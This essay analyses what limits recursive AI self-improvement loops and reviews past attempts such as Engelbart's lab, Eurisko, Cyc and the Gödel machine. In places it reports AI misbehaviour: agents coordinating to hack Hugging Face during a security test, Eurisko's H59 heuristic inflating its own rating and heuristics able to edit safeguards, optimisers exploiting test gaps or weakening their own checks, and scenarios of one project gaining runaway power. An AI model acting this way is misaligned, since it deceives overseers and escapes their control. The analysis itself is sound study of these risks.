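Much of the dispute is about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for five experiments a month at the size of its largest model. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run ten experiments a month on models of the same ability. But it will probably also use the better algorithms to train a more capable model with as much compute as before, and it can still run only five experiments a month at that size. If experiments a hundredth of the size give equally good answers, it can run 500.

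Forethought argues that laboratories don't need full-sized experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer full-sized experiments were possible, yet algorithms kept improving. This is decent evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't show that computing power is unimportant, because laboratories were also hiring quickly and buying more chips.

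Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but the value of other improvements becomes clear only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. A laboratory that tested only small models might have passed it over. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many such ideas because their growing computing power gave them a reason to look. With a fixed stock of chips, they might find other ideas that work at smaller scales.

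AI systems could also save computing power by choosing experiments better, planning each test more carefully and stopping failing ones early. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one there. Their median guess was six times. The survey is small and based on guesses, but the elasticity estimates leave out this gain entirely because they use the number of workers and not their skill. The gain also depends on research judgement, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial did badly at that.

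Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, need few large experiments, so a laboratory short of chips can put more effort into those. In one Forethought researcher's judgement, the true elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and there is a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. These estimates imply that computing power would matter little at first but could stop the acceleration later.

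### An experiment that would decide

The kind of randomised trial that could reveal λ could also measure the elasticity, if a laboratory gave some teams more researchers, some more computing power, some both and some neither. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI agents as a less expensive substitute for extra staff. The increase has to be large. With equal weights and fixed computing power, Forethought's formula predicts these speeds:

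| Elasticity | 4 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 |

Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide the gap between 1.6 and 2.3, but not the gap between 2 and 35. A laboratory could run 100 times as many agents for a trial, though it couldn't hire 100 times as many people. The trial should last long enough for teams to change how they work, because economists usually find higher elasticities over longer periods.

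The laboratory should then test the best ideas from small experiments in larger and larger training runs. If the ideas keep the same ranking, small experiments can substitute for large ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that only a company with enough chips for a frontier training run can continue this test up to frontier scale.

Without such a trial, an assessor can ask how long a finished experiment plan waits for chips. If the wait grows after staff get a better model but the number of completed experiments stays the same, computing power is already holding the project back. A laboratory that takes chips away from paying customers to run experiments probably has the same problem.

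### The length of training runs

A laboratory with plenty of chips may still have to wait for a model to finish training. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that training times for leading language models have grown about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, though its 90% range for the date is 2025 to 2029.

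*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why training runs stop being worthwhile beyond a certain length. A run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, which eventually outweighs the benefit of training for longer. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, and a run of t years keeps the ones it started with. The effective training it completes by a fixed date is then proportional to t · g^(−t), which is greatest when t = 1/ln(g).

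Sevilla and colleagues put the limit on a training run's length at 14 to 15 months. In Epoch AI's newer figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g, the combined yearly improvement, is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. A six-month run still achieves 94% as much as an 8.6-month one.

If software progress became ten times faster, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month, because a longer run would be out of date before it ended. Long training runs therefore hold the loop back less than they first appear to. However, a one-month run on the same chips provides only about an eighth as much raw computation as the longer run it replaces, and the laboratory may need the full amount to reach the next level of ability.

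Laboratories can also keep improving one model after its main training, which avoids the wait. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Some research must also happen in sequence because one experiment's result determines the next experiment, and adding researchers can't shorten that sequence. For a project's last few gains, an assessor can measure the time between the discovery of each gain and the point when a model that included it started doing research. If discoveries come faster but this gap stays the same, the training schedule is limiting the loop.

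### Data from the world

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can make up for this in coding and much of AI research by writing their own problems, but in biology a model may have to wait for a laboratory test, which is slower and more expensive than a check by a program and gives a less clear result.

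Forethought replies that software progress means reaching the same ability with less computing power and less data, so a loop that runs on software progress doesn't need ever more data. This reply depends partly on how software progress is defined. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people measure as algorithmic progress is really better data. If he is right, some past "software" gains came from filtering text, which a laboratory can do only once, or from paying experts to write examples. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this with experiments that vary the algorithm and the data separately.

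How a project teaches its model a new skill suggests whether data will hold the loop back. If the laboratory has to hire experts or collect measurements each time, the loop can go only as fast as that work gets done. If the model can build its own practice tasks, and training on them improves its performance on independently written tasks, data is less of a limit.

### Factories, power and money

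A loop that works through better chips has to wait for factories and buildings, which take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the wait. It starts from OpenAI's stock of computing power, which is worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035.

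Local opposition can stop data centre construction altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. An assessor should check whether a forecast of rapid progress depends on chips that nobody has ordered, or on sites without power or planning permission.

Money limits all of this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Five more years at that rate would multiply it almost a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for current trends to last until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. For a single company, the useful figure is the share of next year's computing bill that its revenue would cover without investors' money.

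### Human review

Checking AI work can become the slowest step simply because the AI produces more. If agents finish 200 changes a day and staff can review 40, 800 changes will be waiting after five days. The laboratory can accept the delay, hire reviewers, or review just a sample and risk keeping more changes that only seem to be improvements.

Unlike a shortage of chips, human checking is a bottleneck that a laboratory can remove whenever it likes. The obvious solution is to have AI do the checking, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable AI oversight as an unsolved problem and say recent models have become harder to oversee. They also worry that people who stop doing the research will lose the expertise to find its faults.

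The assessor should ask what share of AI-written changes a person reviews and how long each change waits for review. A growing wait means review is slowing the loop. If the wait stays short while output rises, the assessor should check whether reviewers have better tools or have started approving more changes without reading them.

### Deliberate pauses

A laboratory or a government may also stop the loop on purpose. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, coordinated and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident gives a laboratory good reason to stop training or using its best models until it has fixed the problem.

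A compulsory pause in every round limits how fast a loop can run. In the earlier example with r = 2, infinitely many software doublings would fit into 41 months, and a single two-month pause only extends this to 43 months. But if the laboratory must spend two months on safety tests after each doubling before it can use the gain, the first four doublings take 14, 10.5, 8 and 6.2 months. Only those four fit into 41 months, and every later doubling must take at least two months.

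Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider rules of this second kind, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. Competition makes such rules harder to keep because a company that stops alone may lose its lead. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend tools for verifying that other companies comply. They warn that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favours.

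To judge whether pauses will slow a project, an assessor should find out what would trigger one, who can order it, and whether the company has ever paused when a trigger occurred. The assessor should also find out what a pause would cover, because the loop continues if a company delays a public release but keeps using the new model for its own research.

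## Test the criteria on past projects

An assessor can try the first four questions on past projects. In each of the four cases below, a group or a program was supposed to keep getting better at improving itself. Three stopped doing so or never started, and nobody has made the fourth work in practice.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart ran the Augmentation Research Center at SRI, a research institute. In 1962 he proposed using computers to help people think, and he intended his own staff to benefit first. They would use each round of tools to build the next, a process he called bootstrapping. Three decades later he was still refining the plan twelve hours a day, according to the introduction to his talk in Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999), *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*.

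In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, linked documents, email and video conferencing. Charles Irby, who was in the audience, recalls being "completely blown away" (*Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*). But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson brought up this history in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They were arguing about whether a small team could improve its tools in private until it pulled far ahead of the world. Engelbart's team seemed to Hanson the best real test of that idea, because it had started early on the most powerful invention of the century, understood in detail what the tools would look like, and had skilled people and many years. Engelbart never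 claimed that his team would take over the world, but if tools that improve tools could give a small group a runaway lead, some sign of it should have appeared there. Hanson saw no such sign, since the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

He explained that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He asked why anyone should expect more from a small team with an AI.

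Yudkowsky replied with two hypothetical calculations. In the first, Engelbart overestimates tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. Most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and cut-and-paste doesn't help with that. An expected gain of 20% therefore turns out to be 2%. In the second, a team creates only 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, as Engelbart got his chips and electricity. If the team becomes 50% better at its own share, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Ten gains of that size would compound to about 5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both limits if it did the thinking itself and took over more and more of the work that outsiders now do.

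On either account, the laboratory had a loop but failed the test of returns, because better tools did little to help the team build the next ones faster. It also depended on inputs that it couldn't improve. The evidence for this is weaker than the debate suggests, because neither man measured the team's productivity, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. The loss of funding makes the case harder to interpret, since it would have stopped even a loop with good returns.

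An assessor watching the 1968 demonstration could easily have seen that the project depended on outside hardware, but not that its returns were poor, because a demonstration shows how good a tool is but not how long it took to build. The assessor would have needed the team's records to check whether later tools took less time to build than earlier ones of similar difficulty.

### How Eurisko changed its own rules

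Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people, whereas the program Douglas Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983) did some of the reasoning about its own methods. It grew out of AM, his earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts. AM relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a new concept. It did well at first, but its performance then declined. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown say AM was ultimately limited because it couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

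Lenat's remedy was to let the program study heuristics in the same way as it studied numbers. The journalist George Johnson compared a concept in Eurisko to a box with slots full of information. A heuristic was another such box, so one heuristic could examine and edit another. Lenat gives this example:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record.
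2. Eurisko found that one of H12's conditions joined several tests with AND, so that all of them had to pass.
3. It made a copy with OR instead, so that any one test was enough.
4. The copy came up for consideration much more often but was no more often relevant, and Eurisko deleted it.
5. Eurisko wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
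6. It gave each of them only some chance of being followed, kept records of how they did, and retained that one and a variant of another.

This is a real loop by the first test, since the program learned something about how to change heuristics and could use it the next time. The method worked only after Lenat broke the heuristics into small pieces. In early versions, a slot held about 60 lines of code, and edits to code that long almost always produced rubbish. When the average fell to 3 lines, many more of the edits made sense.

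The feedback signal was less sound. Eurisko rated each heuristic's worth on a scale up to 1,000, and one of the first that it created, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat couldn't see why it rated so highly. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to build because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. Another heuristic recommended deleting every machine-made heuristic. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

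### The war game and the stall

Eurisko became famous through a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules, and used those to design the next fleet.

Most rivals in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the rival with 15 ships and Eurisko with 81. After four more exchanges, the rival had none left. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

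A simulated battle is a good feedback signal for winning the game, but the game was a poor model of war. Under its rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the largest power of ten below it. Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough crew. Lenat says that the program found loopholes rather than principles of naval design, and that this was fine because the aim was to win. A few of its lessons were more general, such as the rule that the best design is often nearly but not quite extreme, which survived the change of rules and helped produce the 1982 fleet.

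People also did a good deal of the work. Lenat's side entered 146 concepts by hand before Eurisko could play. During 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Results in other fields were mixed. Lenat calls Eurisko's work on designing three-dimensional computer chips "quite successful", and names chip design and Traveller as the two areas where the program found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. It did less well in mathematics, where in about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, of which 11 were valuable heuristics. None of these was a powerful new heuristic specific to the mathematics it was studying. When Eurisko edited its own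 control code, the part that decides what to do next, it always introduced a bug.

Lenat was still optimistic in 1983, and his explanation of why a discovery program fades is about AM. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind edits to longer code are less likely to produce anything useful. Later writers give several reasons why Eurisko stalled. Yudkowsky thinks the program was too weak. It could improve some of its heuristics for changing heuristics, and those made a few more improvements, but then it couldn't find any more to make. LessWrong's history of the program stresses that people had to enter many new concepts and heuristics for every new field. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) concludes from Lenat's work that a discovery program needs a notation that closely matches its subject, so that small changes in the code make meaningful changes in the idea.

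These explanations are compatible, and nobody cited here ran the experiments that would tell them apart. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made the same complaint about AM, calling it a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies examined why it had succeeded and failed. Such a study of Eurisko is now possible. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how hobbyists came across Lenat's files in a public archive in 2023, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running the program. Someone could freeze the original heuristics in one copy, let another copy revise its own, and compare how long each keeps finding useful things. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers ran much the same comparison on their agents.

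Eurisko had a working loop but failed the test of returns, and its bottleneck was hand-entered knowledge. A careful reader could have suspected this in 1983, because the paper reports how credit was divided between Lenat and the program, the daily weeding, and the bugs in the control code. Someone who knew only about the tournament would probably have rated the program far too highly.

### Cyc and the plan to learn by reading

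Lenat concluded that the program had contained too little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense facts by hand, such as that people can't be in two places at once, in a form a computer could reason with. Once Cyc contained enough of them, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading text and asking questions about what it couldn't interpret. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat called the lack of such knowledge the major bottleneck to machines acquiring knowledge automatically.

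Hanson defended Cyc in a 2008 post titled "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky had called Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built and said that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from building it. Lenat thought researchers paid too much attention to a program's architecture and too little to what it knew, and kept starting from scratch instead of building on a shared store of knowledge. Hanson added that no other collection came near Cyc in size, scope and integration, and that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, other serious AI projects would want to import it.

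Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check simple sets of axioms, but nothing in it would connect the string for "Paris" with a city. He added that Cyc couldn't reason with probabilities, sense or act at all, among other things, and that he wouldn't fear it even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon.

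Hanson objected that the test was unfair, because a person who heard and spoke random strings in place of words couldn't hold a conversation either. He thought nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good weak ability to start from.

The objection has some force, but arbitrary symbols alone don't rule out success. A language model also starts with arbitrary numbers in place of words, and it learns how to use them from an enormous amount of text. Cyc's symbols had only the connections that its staff wrote down or that the program deduced from those, so the amount of hand-written material was critical.

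*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that by 1995 the staff had spent a person-century on the project and written about a million axioms. That is about 10,000 axioms per person per year, or 40 per working day. If common sense required 100 million axioms, writing them at that rate would take 10,000 person-years. Cyc had also deduced millions more facts, but these followed from what people had entered, so they added no new information about the world.

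Cyc failed the first test, because people went on doing most of the work of enlarging it. Systems that learned from ordinary text eventually acquired far more everyday knowledge without Cyc. An assessor in 1984 could see that Cyc wasn't adding to its own knowledge, but couldn't have shown that it never would, since nobody knew how much a program had to know before it could learn by reading. A plan that is expected to work only above an unknown threshold is hard to refute. By 1995 the assessor could have asked for a partial result, such as whether Cyc, with a million axioms, needed less human help to absorb a page of text than it had with 100,000. If the reduction was small, there was little reason to expect that another million axioms would let Cyc take over the work.

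### The Gödel machine and the cost of certainty

Eurisko accepted bad changes because its ratings were unreliable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would avoid this by requiring a proof before each change. The program has two parts, one that works on its ordinary task and one that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its code, hardware, surroundings and goal. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now will serve the goal better than continuing to search.

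If the axioms are correct, every change the Gödel machine makes is an improvement, but it may never make one. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved a coding agent by letting it view part of a file instead of all of it. To prove that this change helps, the Gödel machine would need axioms about which programming problems people will bring and how a language model responds to shorter text. Nobody can write the axioms about the model, because we can't yet read a model's weights well enough to predict its behaviour. Testing the change on some programming problems gives useful evidence within hours, though not a proof.

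Even with suitable axioms, the search could take impossibly long. If ten rules of logic could apply at each step, there would be 10^20 possible proofs of 20 steps, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A better search method would help, but the machine can adopt one only after its original method has found a proof that the new one is better. Even with unlimited time, the machine may have to pass up improvements that would work, because the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

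The Gödel machine has an excellent feedback signal and, in theory, a complete loop, but it fails the bottleneck criterion because it can't find proofs fast enough to change anything important. This problem was visible from the design, and Schmidhuber noted that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove.

### The record of earlier picks

People who backed particular projects had a mixed record. Haase recalls that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's hand-entered symbols wouldn't grow into a general intelligence. Lenat and Hanson were right that an AI benefits from knowing a great deal, but the successful systems got their knowledge from text and didn't need Cyc's.

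Yudkowsky also argued more generally in 2008 that an AI which rewrote its own thinking would either stall or explode, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Progress at the AI laboratories of 2026 has so far done neither. That doesn't refute him, since people still do much of the laboratories' work, but it means that a loop can run for years with people in it before anyone learns whether it will stall or explode.

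These judgements are hard to score fairly. When Yudkowsky posted a list of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for the following decade, Hanson pointed out that scoring a forecast properly requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. The debate over Cyc and Eurisko has neither, so an assessor who picks a project today should write down a probability and a date, and ask a critic to do the same.

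### How much four failures can show

Each of these projects fails at least one of the four tests, but an assessor who rejected every project without examining it would get the same result. To show that the tests work, we would also need a project that did bootstrap to pass them.

The best candidate is the computer industry as a whole. Engineers use computers to design chips and write compilers, customers and measurements show which products are better, and the industry has been large enough to improve most of its own inputs. It passes the tests reasonably well and has improved for decades. Engelbart's mouse spread through it after his own team had gone. But, as Yudkowsky notes, no company or country turned an early lead in computing into a runaway advantage. Passing the tests may therefore lead only to steady growth spread over many organisations.

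Hindsight makes the tests look better than they are. A project's fatal weakness is easy to find once you know the project failed, and Yudkowsky and Hanson developed some of the ideas behind the tests by arguing about Engelbart and Lenat. The sample is also biased, because people remember a tournament winner and a famous demonstration, while dozens of duller attempts have left no record. Four cases can show an assessor what a weakness looks like, but not how often projects with that weakness fail.

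The two programs that ran also had very little computing power. A machine 10,000 times as fast as Lenat's could repeat all 1,300 hours of Eurisko's work on Traveller in under eight minutes. Speed alone might not have helped, since most of the same weak edits would still have failed. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a similar loop with a language model writing the edits, and it kept improving. Eurisko's failure is therefore better evidence about programs that edit blindly than about the loop itself. Before rejecting a new project because it resembles Eurisko, an assessor should check whether people still have to enter its concepts for every new field and throw out its bad rules every morning.

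## Trace how a tool could extend its power from one domain to others

A project can pass every test so far and still matter in only one field. A program that keeps getting better at speeding up code doesn't learn to run a shipping company by doing so. To judge whether a project could gain broader power, an assessor has to work out how an advantage in one domain could lead to an advantage in the next.

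### A company that improves its own tools

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which Hanson asked readers to judge as investors would. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool aids another if people use the first when they improve the second. These links can form a circle, as when better lathes help to make better gears, which go into better lathes. A set of tools improves fastest when the circle is short and each link is strong.

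UberTool has found a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions improving them together. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and work on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stop only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

Even a tiny chance of that would be worth a lot of money, so Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the chance was even that high. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He also could not recall a small team that had suddenly gained great power this way. Engelbart's laboratory, the closest real attempt he knew of, did not gain such power.

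Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of human brains, farming or industry. He added that if an innovation honestly looked larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller effect. Hanson's count is a fair reason to start from a low estimate, but three cases are too few to show much about what a fourth would require.

### Whether gains stay with one project

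Yudkowsky answered, as he had about Engelbart's team, that a company can speed up only the progress it produces itself. If a team's new tool makes it 50% more productive, and that leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%, the team ends up 1.67 times as productive, which is too little to outcompete a world with a thousand times as many people. Each input that a company learns to make for itself is one more thing its improvements can speed up.

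Yudkowsky's extreme case was a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself. He guessed that someone with a modern computer in 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, because computers depend on chip factories that didn't exist then. Someone with a nanofactory and a library of designs might manage it, because the machine contains its own supply chain. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a machine to appear overnight. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. Several countries might approach full self-replication together, without any of them ever gaining a sudden lead.

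Hanson replied that futurists tend to expect too much self-sufficiency. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build than one in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build it. Small isolated groups do get more capable over time, but small groups that trade stay far ahead of them. He also denied that automation must bring production into one place, since different groups could each automate one part and ship the results to each other. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers did their hard work on their own processors instead of sending it to distant specialists. That example is weaker now, because people send much of their hardest computing, including most use of large language models, to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

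They also disagreed about whether rivals could use each other's advances. Hanson expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating "content", small pieces of knowledge and skill that developers could share through common standards. The whole industry might then grow quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different basic designs would form concepts in what were, in effect, different languages, and so would have little they could share. Hanson answered that a runaway lead would require many deep design insights, one after another. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which he thought was still far too little. He saw no evidence that even twenty such insights existed.

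Later experience supports Hanson's view that most insights are small. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, and much less through breakthroughs such as the transformer. That doesn't settle whether the insights leak to other companies. A company can keep a hundred small changes secret, so that a rival has to discover them all itself. But as Burtsev notes, laboratories also watch their competitors, reuse the same software, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes use the same models.

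The speed of progress may matter more than the amount of leakage. Suppose rivals match every improvement after six months. If the leader's software gets twice as good every year, it stays about 1.4 times as good as theirs. If it gets twice as good every month, it stays 64 times as good. Yudkowsky made a similar point about simulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, for whom a 50-minute head start is nearly a year of work. The slow spread of earlier technologies, Hanson's best evidence, is therefore less useful for predicting what would happen if one project reached such a speed than for judging whether it could do so alone. An assessor can estimate the lead from how long a project's software takes to get twice as good and how long rivals took to match its last few improvements.

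### Six steps from one task to many

Several steps separate a useful program from an UberTool, and a project can stall at any of them.

| Step | What it needs | Sign of success | Usual point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise one checkable task | A quick and reliable test | Gains on cases its makers didn't choose | It exploits gaps in the test |
| Optimise parts of itself | Parts that resemble the task | The new version improves unfamiliar cases more than the old one does with equal computing power | It gets faster but finds no new ideas |
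| Build feedback signals for new domains | Outcomes that someone can observe | Each new domain takes less human work than the last | The new signal rewards the wrong thing |
| Turn gains into money, data and computing power | Customers who pay more than the service costs | Revenue pays for a growing share of research | Competition passes the gains to customers |
| Choose its own targets | Records of which earlier choices paid off | Its choices turn out better than the staff's | It picks whatever is easiest to score |
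| Improve chips and physical production | Instruments, factories and suppliers | Finished parts perform as predicted | One outside input still sets the pace |

Real projects may take these steps in a different order or work on several at once. The example of a hypothetical company that sells a code optimiser shows how each step could lead to the next. The optimiser takes a customer's software, has a language model propose faster versions, tests them, and keeps the fastest one that passes.

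### From customers' code to its own

The first step suits a program well because the customer wants the same results in less running time, and a computer can measure both. However, the optimiser can break cases that the tests leave out. If no test of a payroll program includes 29 February, the optimiser can save time by removing the code that handles leap years. The company should therefore measure its gains on software that nobody used while developing the optimiser, and compare the results of the original and optimised versions on real inputs.

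The optimiser is software, so the second step is to run it on its own code. Suppose its search and testing code takes 40% of its running time, and a language model the company rents takes the other 60%. If the optimiser doubles the speed of its own code, the total time falls by a fifth, and it can try 25% more ideas in the same time. Even if its own code took no time, it could try only 67% more. To go further, the company has to run or train the model itself instead of renting it, so that the optimiser can work on that too. More attempts also bring only limited gains if the optimiser keeps trying the same kinds of change, as with the compiler that compiles itself.

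Gains within one domain tend to fade. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026 preprint) describes a loop in which six leading models edited their own scaffolds, using records of their successes and failures, while their weights stayed fixed. The average score rose by 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third, so each later round added about 40% as much as the one before. Gains shrank partly because the average had reached 91.3 out of 100, and models that started with lower scores generally kept more of their early pace.

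Burtsev models this kind of fading with a fixed limit on what one approach to research can achieve. The difficulty of each further gain is inversely proportional to the distance left to that limit. If a loop starts with a reproduction number of 2, the number therefore falls to 1 halfway to the limit, unless the loop's feedback gets stronger. A new domain gives the project more room to improve, but it prolongs the loop only if gains there help the improver.

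### Into domains without a ready-made test

Some evidence suggests that a project can carry both its skill and its method of improving into a new domain. Training on programming puzzles raised the maths score of Zhao and colleagues' model, and the self-editing agents in *Hyperagents* carried their method of improvement over to grading mathematics. However, those domains already had answers to check against.

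The code optimiser could move most easily to a domain like delivery planning, because it can write route-planning programs and a simulator can score the routes. Legal contracts are much harder. The optimiser would have to gather old contracts and the disputes that followed, write a scoring rule, and test the rule on contracts it had not seen. Lawyers would then try to write bad contracts that scored well. Few contracts ever reach a court, and those that do may take years, so the optimiser would learn slowly even if it did everything right.

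Tan and colleagues argue that a new loop needs only tasks that someone can run and observe, at least a rough way to check them, and a scaffold to start from. A project can also begin with a single stage. In materials research, for example, a loop could improve predictions of a material's properties while people still chose the candidates and made the samples. The records from that stage might then help the project start on the next.

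They haven't shown that this works across domains, but they propose a test. If scaffolds developed separately for unrelated tasks share some entries, something general has carried over; otherwise, each domain starts from scratch. A simpler check is to count the days of expert work each new domain required. If the first took 400 days, the second 200 and the third 100, the tool is getting better at extending itself. If every domain takes 400, the company still relies on experts to extend the tool, as a consultancy would.

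A system that writes its own checks can also raise its score by making them easier. Tan and colleagues therefore want at least one measure to stay where the system can't edit it, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code. They also propose, as a law, that no loop creates ability and every real gain comes from outside. This is close to true by definition, because they count a checker's verdict as outside information. Under that definition, even AlphaZero's superhuman play came from the rules of the game. The claim is still useful in practice, because a code optimiser can't work out how a drug affects patients by analysing code, so someone has to measure or buy that information.

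### Whether checkability decides which domains get a loop

Tan and colleagues make the stronger claim that whether a domain gets a loop depends much more on how easily someone can check its work than on the skill of the models. To support this, they counted 55 published loops in 22 domains and graded each domain from 1 to 5. In grade 1, a program can check the work by running a test or comparing an answer. Checking requires a simulation in grade 2, someone to reproduce a published result in grade 3, and a laboratory instrument or other equipment in grade 4. In grade 5, only an expert can judge the work.

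Domains in grades 1 to 3 have 53 of the 55 loops. The other two are in robotic manipulation and law, and the law loop covered only the narrow task of classifying criminal charges. Eight domains have no loops. The rank correlation between a domain's grade and its number of loops is −0.75, where −1 would mean that harder checking always went with fewer loops.

Loops are also more common where models are more skilled, with a correlation of 0.64 across the 17 domains that had a usable score. To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues calculated the correlation for each factor with the other held constant. The correlation was still −0.67 for checkability but fell to 0.45 for skill, which was not statistically significant. They highlight economics, clinical medicine, law, history and philosophy, where models score between 67.8 and 80.8. These scores are higher than in some domains with loops,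 but the five domains have only one loop between them, in law.

The link between checkability and loops is strong, but the data can't establish that checkability matters more than skill. With only 17 domains, the rough 95% range for skill's correlation is −0.06 to 0.77, and for checkability's it is −0.26 to −0.88. Ignoring sign, these ranges overlap a great deal.

The skill scores are a bigger problem, because in those five domains they come from exams. Tan and colleagues compared exam-style and practical benchmarks in six areas and found that the best scores were 35 to 83 points lower on the practical ones. In medicine, the top score was 97.4 on questions from a licensing exam and 62.1 in simulated consultations. Most of these scores come from different models, and some of the practical results are old, so the gaps are only approximate. Even so, some of these domains may lack loops simply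 because models aren't yet good at the work.

The counting rules also bias the census towards this conclusion. A system enters the census only if its makers report a result on a named benchmark, and domains that are hard to check have fewer benchmarks. A law firm that improved its software every month using its partners' comments wouldn't count. In August 2026, Tan and colleagues added 33 loops and noted that none fell in grades 4 or 5. But they had also added four easy-to-check domains to hold the testbeds that newer systems used. The correlation doesn't depend on those added domains, since it was −0.79 with the original 18 domains and 22 loops.

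Researchers' preference for easily checked topics could also explain part of the pattern, as it could for the ranking of feedback signals. The census is good evidence that a new project will close its first loop where a computer can check the work, but weak evidence that loops can't be closed in other domains, especially by a system that learns to build its own checks.

### Turning better code into money and data

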